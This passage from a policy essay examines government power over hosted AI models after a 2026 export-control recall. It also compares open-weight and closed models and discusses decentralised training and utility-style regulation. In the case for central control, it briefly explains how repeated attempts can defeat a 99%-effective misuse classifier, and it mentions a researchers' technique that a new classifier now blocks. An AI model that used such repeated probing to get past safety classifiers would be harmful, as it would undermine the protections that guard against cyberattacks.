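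The government could argue that users might copy the model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds with the example of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can, with much effort, work back from object code to the source code, yet the rules exclude object code from this kind of export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has suggested that a single answer from a model might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop something the rules already control. The letter, however, named the two models and no particular answers.

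The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Members of Congress from both parties had already asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

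On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. His letter set no criteria for doing so, and it gave neither Anthropic nor its customers a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

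OpenAI faced the same pressure before it released its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict the release. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. The next day, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it was complying because this was the quickest way to a general release, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

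### One letter to one company

The government wrote to Anthropic, and Fable, a model the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, stopped working that evening. The government did not have to find Fable's users or seize any equipment. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter could have stopped further downloads from Anthropic but not the use of existing copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, though he thinks export controls can still work at other points.

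The government only had to ask OpenAI. Just Security noted that an executive order could not have created compulsory licensing without support from an existing or new law, but OpenAI had just watched the government use an existing law against its main rival. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this threat made the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

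The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group Protect Democracy sued for information about it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

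Fable had been on sale for only three days when it disappeared. Few customers had rebuilt their work around it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. The episode is good evidence of how fast a government can act through a host, but the harm would probably be much greater if a model disappeared after a business had relied on it for a year.

### The case for central control

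Defenders of hosting first point to misuse, because a host can see patterns that no single answer reveals. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.99^100 is about 0.63. A host can notice the repeated failures and close the account. If the attacker runs a model at home, nobody else sees the failed attempts, and the attacker may be able to remove the safeguards altogether.

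A host can also correct a fault for every user at once. Anthropic's new classifier, which was ready within 18 days of the order, blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. If a fault is too serious to correct, the host can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did within hours. The host is also answerable for what happens, because a court or regulator can find Anthropic much more easily than it can find everyone who has downloaded a model.

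The best argument for host control is that it makes wide access possible. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The company accepted a large safety margin so that the public could use the model's other abilities. Without a host to enforce the safeguards, a cautious developer might have limited the model to a few selected partners.

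Critics reply that the June recall improved safety very little. Anthropic's tests suggest that an attacker could have found the same vulnerabilities with Kimi K2.7, which a letter to Anthropic did not restrict. People using Fable to repair their own software also lost access to the model. A recall helps only while the withdrawn model can do something dangerous that others cannot, and rivals often catch up within months.

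Defenders can answer that a few months may be enough for the owners of important software to fix many flaws, if they get a powerful tool before attackers do. This depends on how fast they install the repairs, which varies widely. Because the argument relies on a head start, it is stronger for a model that is clearly ahead, as Anthropic says Mythos 5 was, than for the behaviour that led to the June order.

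### The case against it

Monitoring for attackers requires the host to process everyone's requests. A lawyer's draft, a journalist's notes and a company's unpublished designs may be stored on the host's computers for a month, where an employee, a hacker or a government with a court order could read them. The 30-day limit reduces this risk, and hosts are trying to develop detection methods that reveal less about users. Critics can reply that Anthropic introduced the retention rule itself and could lengthen the period.

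Censorship would be hard to notice. A host could block political opinions with the same kind of classifier it uses to block hacking instructions, or could train the model to give slightly different answers. The Center for American Progress worries that the administration could secretly demand such changes as a condition of release. It cites the president's executive order against "woke AI" and the Defense Department's legal fight with Anthropic, which began in February. It also imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other. No case of either is documented, but outsiders would have trouble finding one under an unpublished framework.

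In a broader argument about European rights, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) calls the power of AI companies "private governance", because their terms of service can determine what research people may do, how long the company keeps their data and when it suspends an account. Marciniak thinks the danger is greatest when a service is important to people's lives, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed. He does not think size is wrong in itself.

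Defenders can accept much of this and blame the procedure rather than the hosting. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process, set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress also wants the executive to have temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

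The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that good procedure would last, arguing that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The June events partly support this view. The executive order disclaimed licensing, but ten days later the government achieved much the same effect with a different law. Limits in one law will not protect anyone if officials can use another, so the Center for American Progress wants safeguards that apply whatever authority the government relies on.

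It also matters whom a host is answerable to. Anthropic answered to the Commerce Department within 90 minutes, but its customers had no say in the order or in the terms that ended it, and the settlement gave them no right to be told about future orders.

Spreading models among many owners would weaken these powers but not remove them. A government could still control the sale of chips or prosecute people for what they do with a model. But it would have to act in many more places, and people would have more time to object.

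### Factory workers or customers?

Factory workers could also leave for another factory, so the comparison with users of hosted AI is a matter of degree. A worker who depended on one employer in a small town had little choice, while a skilled worker in a large city might have had plenty. What a user loses when a model disappears, or when its terms become unacceptable, is roughly

loss = (income × share of work done through the model × fall in output with the best alternative) + cost of switching

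The first part lasts as long as the user has to manage with the alternative, while the user pays the switching cost once. The figures below are illustrative.

| User | Monthly income | Share of work done through the model | Fall in output with the best alternative | Cost of switching | Loss in the first month, as a share of income | Loss over a year, as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
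| Occasional user | $4,000 | 5% | 10% | $10 | 1% | 1% |
| Programmer with a good alternative | $8,000 | 80% | 5% | $500 | 10% | 5% |
| Programmer with a poor alternative | $8,000 | 80% | 40% | $500 | 38% | 33% |
| Software firm built on one model | $200,000 | 100% | 10% | $150,000 | 85% | 16% |

The occasional user is a customer who can go elsewhere. The software firm suffers most if the model is suddenly withdrawn, because it has to test and adapt its whole product at once, but it recovers if it survives the first months. The programmer with a poor alternative is most like a factory worker, because the loss hardly shrinks with time. That programmer would accept much worse terms before leaving, which also gives the host more room to raise its price.

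Marciniak explains that switching becomes more expensive as customers adapt their data, working methods, security checks and staff skills to one company's system, because all of these have to change when they leave. He does not measure the cost, and the rapid shifts in market share among the leading labs suggest that many businesses can still afford to switch. Spencer Fane recommends that businesses require their software suppliers to show that they can substitute another model.

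Employees have less freedom than these figures suggest, because their employer chooses the model. They may be unable to inspect a system that schedules their work or judges their performance, and to switch models they would have to find another job. Their situation is closer to a factory worker's than any subscriber's is, though their employer has at least as much power over them as the host does.

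Users outside the United States also risk having one foreign government restrict several of their suppliers. A French company with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI was exposed to this in June, when the US government restricted the newest models from both within two weeks. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported alarm among politicians around the world about their countries' dependence on American AI. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* quoted a British founder who had learned not to rely too heavily on AI and to have a contingency plan.

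Older American models remained available to these users, so none of them had to stop work altogether. But a second supplier protects a customer only against problems that the two suppliers do not share. A second American host adds very little protection for a foreign business worried about the US government. A somewhat weaker model may add a great deal if it runs under another government's laws or on the company's own machines.

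## Open-weight models and privately owned hardware

A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer retires it or a government orders the developer to stop offering it. People often call such models decentralised, but the word can mean that many parties hold the weights, run the model on their own machines, or train it together. Anyone can download Kimi K3, for example, but very few people own a computer that could run it, and a single Chinese company, Moonshot AI, trained it.

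### How far open models trail closed ones

Holding the weights protects a business only if the model is good enough for its work. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

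For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous because a model that is probably worse can still pass. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

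Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro was already five months old, so by score alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. The 5% rule gives a shorter lag because it allows for the chance that K2.6 is actually the more capable model.

Epoch thinks the real gap may be larger still, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for public tests. The index also covers only models with enough public results, and the leading labs don't always release their best models, as Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos showed.

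Amazon's results for Ergo, an open-weight model it released on 1 December 2026, show how much the choice of test matters. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on DeepSWE, a public programming test, and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training data.

| Test (score out of 100) | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed, April 2026) |
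|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

The open models lead on the public test but are far behind on the private ones. Amazon had no reason to make Ergo look worse than it is, so the private results are probably the better guide to difficult work. On both sets of private tasks, the two open models beat GPT-5.5, then seven months old, but not the closed models available to customers that week.

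The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, puts it at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about 7 months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

Researchers disagree about whether open models are catching up. Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by its measure the lag has grown slightly. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that it is shrinking. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. This took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began in 2024, and 4.8 months in the current era of agents. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

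Much of this disagreement comes from what each group measured. Cloutier and colleagues chose a fixed target, while Epoch's target moves whenever a lab releases a better model. Open developers can get faster at copying the first model of an era and still be as far behind the newest one. The halving also depends on starting the current era with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Cloutier and colleagues also report that Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

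### Mozilla's more hopeful figures

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026, updated in September) presents open models as having caught up on capability and price. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a declared interest in the result. Its chief technology officer writes that Mozilla exists because one company tried to control access to the web, and that the same is happening with AI.

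On 1 September, the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leader at 60% of the price. On Epoch's index, Mozilla found a gap of five points, compared with Epoch's average of eight. These figures describe one day, five weeks after Moonshot published K3's weights, so they probably show a smaller gap than usual. Mozilla says the gap resets with every round of releases.

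Mozilla also estimated the lag from data collected by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. The length of task that closed models can finish half the time was doubling every 5.5 months, and Mozilla put open models 4.4 months behind:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

If the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about 7 hours. Mozilla found that open models were improving faster, with the length of task they can handle doubling every 3.9 months. They would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued, but Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and the lag that Epoch measures has not been shrinking. Mozilla and Epoch use different methods, but their estimates of the lag in 2026 are almost the same.

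Mozilla, which supports open models, also reports evidence of their weaknesses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the facts scattered through a very long document, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro found 41%. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the training-data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who has the weights can run and adapt the model but can't rebuild it, and so depends on the developer for a successor.

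### What fits on a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single NVIDIA RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

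The card's memory limits the size of the model:

memory needed = weights + record of the conversation + overhead

An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, or 29.8 gibibytes, the slightly larger unit that Epoch uses. Epoch allows 2 gibibytes for overhead and 6.6 for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, which leaves about 21 for the weights. Storing weights at roughly 4 bits instead of 16 reduces them to about 0.54 bytes each, with some loss of quality, so the card can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

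Longer conversations reduce this limit. Epoch estimates that a reasoning model writing 20,000 tokens needs about 15 gibibytes for the record, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. The 40 billion limit is therefore optimistic for reasoning models, which are often the ones people most want to run.

By late October 2026, Epoch had not repeated this measurement. The closest thing to an update is in Mozilla's report. In September 2026, the best model that ran on a single GPU scored 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that ran on one server scored 10 points below. In Epoch's 2025 data, the best model small enough for a gaming card scored 53 on the same index, 16 points behind GPT-5's 69. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis has since revised its index and a single GPU can be a data-centre chip with far more memory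 than a gaming card. But they fit Hegghammer's experience that his home models fell further behind after late 2025.

### The largest open models

The best open models have also grown much faster than the memory on gaming cards. The table shows how much space each model's weights take up at half a byte per weight, and how many 32-gigabyte cards are needed to hold them.

| Model | Weights published | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | 32-gigabyte cards |
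|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 35 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 203 GB | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 18 |

The figure for K3 comes from *Kimi K3*, by its developer Moonshot AI. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists the same size and a 4-bit format. The figure for Ergo comes from a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

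In 2023, an enthusiast with two or three gaming cards could run Llama 2 70B, the first open model to approach the frontier. K3 would need at least 44 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $110,000 at $2,500 each and use about 25 kilowatts at full power. With Epoch's figure of 0.54 bytes per weight and its allowances for overhead, K3 would need 51 cards, before adding memory for any conversation.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. An owner could therefore keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower than a graphics card's. At 4 bits, the computer would still have to read about 52 gigabytes for every token. A computer with 1.4 terabytes of memory that could read 100 gigabytes a second would write fewer than two tokens a second. This might be fast enough for a question left overnight, but not for an agent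 that writes hundreds of thousands of tokens.

A well-funded business could run K3 on its own hardware. The eight-chip Lenovo machine that Wani and colleagues priced at about $1 million over five years has roughly 2.3 terabytes of chip memory, enough to hold K3 and many conversations at once. But few businesses could keep the machine busy enough to justify the cost.

Most users of the largest open models therefore rent them from a host. One host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Customers can move between hosts of the same model, as Hegghammer can, but each host can still read or refuse their requests. Renting an open model spreads control of the model, but a fairly small number of owners still hold the machines.

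Technical difficulty also limits who runs open models. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached working products 12 percentage points less often. When asked what made open models hard to use, 27% of developers named the cost of computing, 24% named maintenance, and 17% said the models were not good enough.

### Training a model on scattered machines

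Decentralised training can also mean two things. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company that trains one model across several of its own sites from a community that trains one over the internet with nobody in charge. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. This would help a company that couldn't get enough electricity in one place, and that company alone would still own the model.

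Training over the internet is difficult because the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the model. In the simplest method, each participant holds a full copy of the model, trains it on different text and sends the others a correction for every weight. For a model with 72 billion weights, at 4 bytes per correction, each exchange is 288 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second would take nearly 11 hours to send it, while a data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second would take about six seconds. If a training run needed 100,000 exchanges, uploads over the home connection would take more than 120 years.

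Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, says in *Decentralized Training Looms* that internet bandwidth is 100 to 1,000 times lower than bandwidth inside a data centre. It argues that this slows training but doesn't make it impossible, because researchers can redesign the method to send much less data.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest training run of this kind up to March 2026. Participants trained their copies separately for a while, then exchanged corrections compressed more than 146-fold. On the 60-megabit connection, this would cut each upload from 11 hours to about four and a half minutes. If participants exchanged corrections once every 30 steps, the 100,000-step run would need about ten days of uploads.

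Anyone with the right equipment could join or leave Covenant's training run at any time. But each participant needed eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chips to hold and train the model, and a machine with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that about 20 participants joined. Clark thought the finished model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

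To include people with gaming cards, the system has to divide the model so that each participant trains only a part. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) explains that small machines don't have enough memory to hold the whole model, but that dividing it forces the machines to exchange data constantly, so one slow or missing machine can delay the rest. With either approach, the organisers must also reward useful work and reject sabotage. Covenant's run used software that scored each participant's corrections before adding them to the model.

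*Agora* (2026) reports that the divided approach can work with ordinary equipment. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The organisers also used a few machines of their own. Because each machine held only part of the model, no single party had the complete weights, and the paper also describes an extension that would stop anyone from extracting the weights.

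Participants shared the work of training Pluralis-8B, but none of them received the whole model. Keeping the weights divided might let contributors earn money from the model, since nobody could copy it and compete with them. But a participant who wanted to use the model would have to rely on the network to keep running, much as a customer relies on a host.

Dividing the model also makes slow participants a problem. Toth and Oprisa (2026), who work for a company that develops decentralised AI, tested one solution in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*. They gave each part of the model its own training goal, so that participants could work separately, and accepted only updates that arrived before a deadline. In a small simulation, a deadline that let in 86% of updates gave almost the same quality as waiting for everyone, while one that let in only 22% gave clearly worse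 quality. With the looser deadline, the simulated training took nearly five times as long as it would have if every machine had been fast and reliable.

These projects are still tiny compared with commercial ones. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of text, according to a common rule. The table's figures for the two community runs are calculated from this rule, and those for the commercial models are Epoch's estimates. The GPT-5 figure is speculative.

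| Model | Who trained it | Approximate operations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1/18 |
| Covenant-72B | About 20 participants with eight B200 chips each | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 | 12 times |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | 140 times |

The computing power used for decentralised training has grown about 20-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. At that rate, a community run would reach GPT-5's scale in less than two years. Epoch thinks this is technically feasible but doubts that these groups will match the frontier labs' computing power this decade. That doubt is reasonable, because repeating Covenant's run at 140 times the scale in the same time would take about 22,000 B200 chips. People who own that many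 can usually earn more by renting them out, and by then the frontier labs will be using far more computing power than GPT-5 needed.

Better methods can solve much of the communication problem, but someone still has to pay for the chips. For now, the supply of good open models depends on companies and governments that can pay for training and are willing to publish the result.

### Why companies give weights away

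A company can afford to publish weights if it earns its money elsewhere, as Meta did from advertising when it published Llama. NVIDIA, which publishes models such as Nemotron 3 Ultra, sells more chips if many people run AI. Amazon rents out computers and designs its own chips.

Chinese developers have a harder problem, because several of them mainly sell models. They can charge for hosting, but other hosts can sell the same model more cheaply. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that they are trying various commercial strategies of uncertain long-term viability. Some already withhold their strongest models. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, as available only through an API, while many of its smaller Qwen models are free to download. DeepSeek raised its output price 2.3- to 4.6-fold on 16 August 2026, which Mozilla calls the first such price rise for an open model.

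An open licence limits the effect of a price rise like this, since customers can move to another host or run the model themselves. But developers can change the licence for the next model. K3 came with Moonshot's own licence instead of a standard one, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

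Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes the Chinese government's support for open models as a hedge against American restrictions on computing. This support also encourages the Chinese chip industry and spreads Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Beijing can pursue these aims without letting companies publish every model. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese officials talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which develops GLM, about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models.

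Later that month Moonshot published K3's weights anyway, a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable model. The Jamestown Foundation expects that China may sort models into tiers, with stricter rules for the riskier ones. China might then go on publishing ordinary models while keeping its best ones at home.

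If developers stopped releasing new open models, everyone could keep the old ones, but these would soon fall further behind closed models. By Mozilla's estimates, an open model 4.4 months behind today would be 16.4 months behind after a year, and closed models could handle tasks about eight times as long.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, warned that American businesses were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. Their inquiry began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are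 easy to adapt, and that no American open model offered the same combination.

Airbnb said it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the models help with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and write about 250,000 summaries of support cases and calls each day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer, so figures for spending on models miss much of this use.

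The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI could be worse, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from.

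The comparison with network equipment works better for security than for dependence. A model may have flaws or biases that ordinary tests miss, and these remain wherever it runs. But the committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Alibaba also cannot switch off the copies on Airbnb's servers, whereas a maker of network equipment can stop supplying parts and updates.

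DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months, but the company could keep using the old model in the meantime. Anthropic's customers could not keep using Fable when it disappeared one evening in June. American companies depend on Chinese developers for the next model, which Beijing could withhold or Moonshot and Alibaba could decide to charge for.

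According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report's 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. For a business that wants independence, a ban would remove some of its best alternatives to the American labs, while good American open models would give it new ones. According to Mozilla, Washington had already debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it.

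### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the House report. Amazon said customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). In Amazon's tests, Ergo ranked first among American open models on all seven coding benchmarks. On Amazon's private software tasks, Ergo cost $1.41 per task and took 14.3 minutes, while Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $1.58 and took 21.7 minutes. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did better on most of the public tests.

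Ergo weakens the committees' claim that no American model could compete on price and performance, though most of these results come from Amazon. It also shows how a sponsor can benefit from giving a model away. Customers can download the weights and run Ergo with the usual free software, but Amazon has optimised it for its own chips. The ordinary version on Amazon's cloud writes more than 400 tokens a second. A faster version, available only in limited preview on Amazon's newest chip system, reaches 2,200 (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Customers who choose Ergo for its independence may still find that it runs best on Amazon's cloud.

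Amazon's comparison included eight open-weight models from companies in the United States, China and France, so the loss of one sponsor would not end the supply. But the best models come from fewer companies, and only three of the eight scored above 50 on Amazon's private software tasks. A sponsor can also change its release policy, as Meta did in April 2026 when it offered Muse Spark only through its own service after publishing its Llama models, although an open version of Muse Spark was available by December.

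## Utility regulation, public ownership and competition policy

Open-weight models limit the power of the companies that own AI only while someone keeps publishing good open models. Governments could impose more lasting limits by regulating these companies as utilities, taking them over, enforcing competition law or building public alternatives.

### Which parts of AI resemble a utility

Sitaraman describes a family resemblance based on whether many activities depend on a business, whether it sells a service that customers cannot trade, and whether competition works poorly. Competition can fail because the business is a natural monopoly, because it is difficult for customers to switch, because firms must connect to one another, as postal services do across borders, or because a customer has no real choice at the point of sale.

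Lawmakers used utility law to stop monopoly abuses, but also to get networks built across whole regions, keep services running and prevent ruinous competition. AI could have some of these problems without the others.

Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The table applies the test to each, with open-weight models on a separate line.

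| Part of the industry | Do many activities depend on it? | Is it a service that customers cannot trade? | Does competition work poorly? | Resemblance to a utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | No, buyers can resell them | Yes, one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators | Partial |
| Cloud computing | Yes | Yes | Largely, since three firms have 62% of revenue and switching is costly | Strong |
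| Hosted frontier models | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Uncertain |
| Open-weight models | Yes | No, anyone can copy the file | No, because many hosts can sell the same model | Weak |
| Applications | Usually not | Yes | Usually not | Weak |

Cloud computing fits the utility model best. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025) puts Amazon's share of cloud revenue at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Analysis Outlines Solutions to Fix Lack of Competition* also identifies opaque pricing and high switching costs as problems. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people depend on the cloud without choosing it, for example when they file taxes or book a doctor's appointment.

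Hosted models are a hard case for utility regulation because many start-ups depend on them, but the leading labs have been taking customers from one another and cutting prices. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) argue that such a market can still be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for a few months after releasing a major model. They think this could hurt customers more than an ordinary monopoly, because small advantages grow quickly when technology is changing fast. That is plausible for a start-up whose competitor gets the best model first, but less convincing for a business that can wait three months for a rival lab to catch up.

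Most applications have many competitors, though a personal agent that has stored years of data about someone's habits could be very hard to leave. Chips are goods, so utility law fits them poorly, but Nvidia may still have enough market power to warrant scrutiny under competition law.

### A duty to treat customers alike

English courts have required innkeepers to serve travellers without unfair discrimination since at least the fourteenth century. Ramzanali and Rajan want a similar rule for AI developers that sell access to their models. A developer could not unreasonably give one customer worse prices, speed or quality than another in a similar position, and its own products would count as customers. It could still charge more for faster service and refuse to serve criminals or hostile states.

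Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose programming tool relied on Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025 its sales were running at $100 million a year, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. Soon after the press reported a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf it would cut off direct access to some Claude models within five days. A spokesperson said Anthropic was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold a competing programming tool, Claude Code.

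The proposed rule would have stopped Anthropic from restricting Windsurf's access to Claude. But Anthropic was short of chips, so serving Windsurf meant serving other customers less, and a regulator would have had to decide how much each customer should fairly get. The rule might also have made Anthropic supply a company that its main rival was about to buy, and the rival could then have studied Claude's answers.

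The sale to OpenAI fell through, and another company bought what remained of Windsurf after Google hired its chief executive. Windsurf now lets users choose from more than 20 models, and its default is based on Claude. Being able to switch models helped it survive, although some users left during the dispute.

Subtler discrimination would be harder to prove, because a customer cannot easily tell whether the host is deliberately slowing its requests. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation which found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for chips to serve its partner, an AI developer. Unlike an ordinary customer, the FTC can demand internal documents.

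### Setting a price

A traditional utility regulator lets a company charge enough to cover its running costs, replace its equipment as it wears out and pay investors a fair return:

yearly revenue = running costs + depreciation + (allowed return × value of equipment not yet paid off)

The table shows the last two items in the first year for $1 billion of equipment, with an illustrative return of 10%.

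| Equipment | Assumed useful life | Depreciation | Return to investors | Total to recover from customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 40 years | $25 million | $100 million | $125 million |
| Power station | 30 years | $33 million | $100 million | $133 million |
| AI chips | 5 years | $200 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| AI chips | 3 years | $333 million | $100 million | $433 million |

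If a regulator misjudges the power station's lifespan by ten years, the total changes by 7%. Misjudging the chips' lifespan by two years changes it by 44%, and estimates differ by at least that much. Cloud companies assume five or six years, while Kshirsagar estimates one to three. If the regulator assumes five years and the company has to replace the chips after three, $400 million remains unpaid. Either customers keep paying for chips that nobody uses, or investors lose the money.

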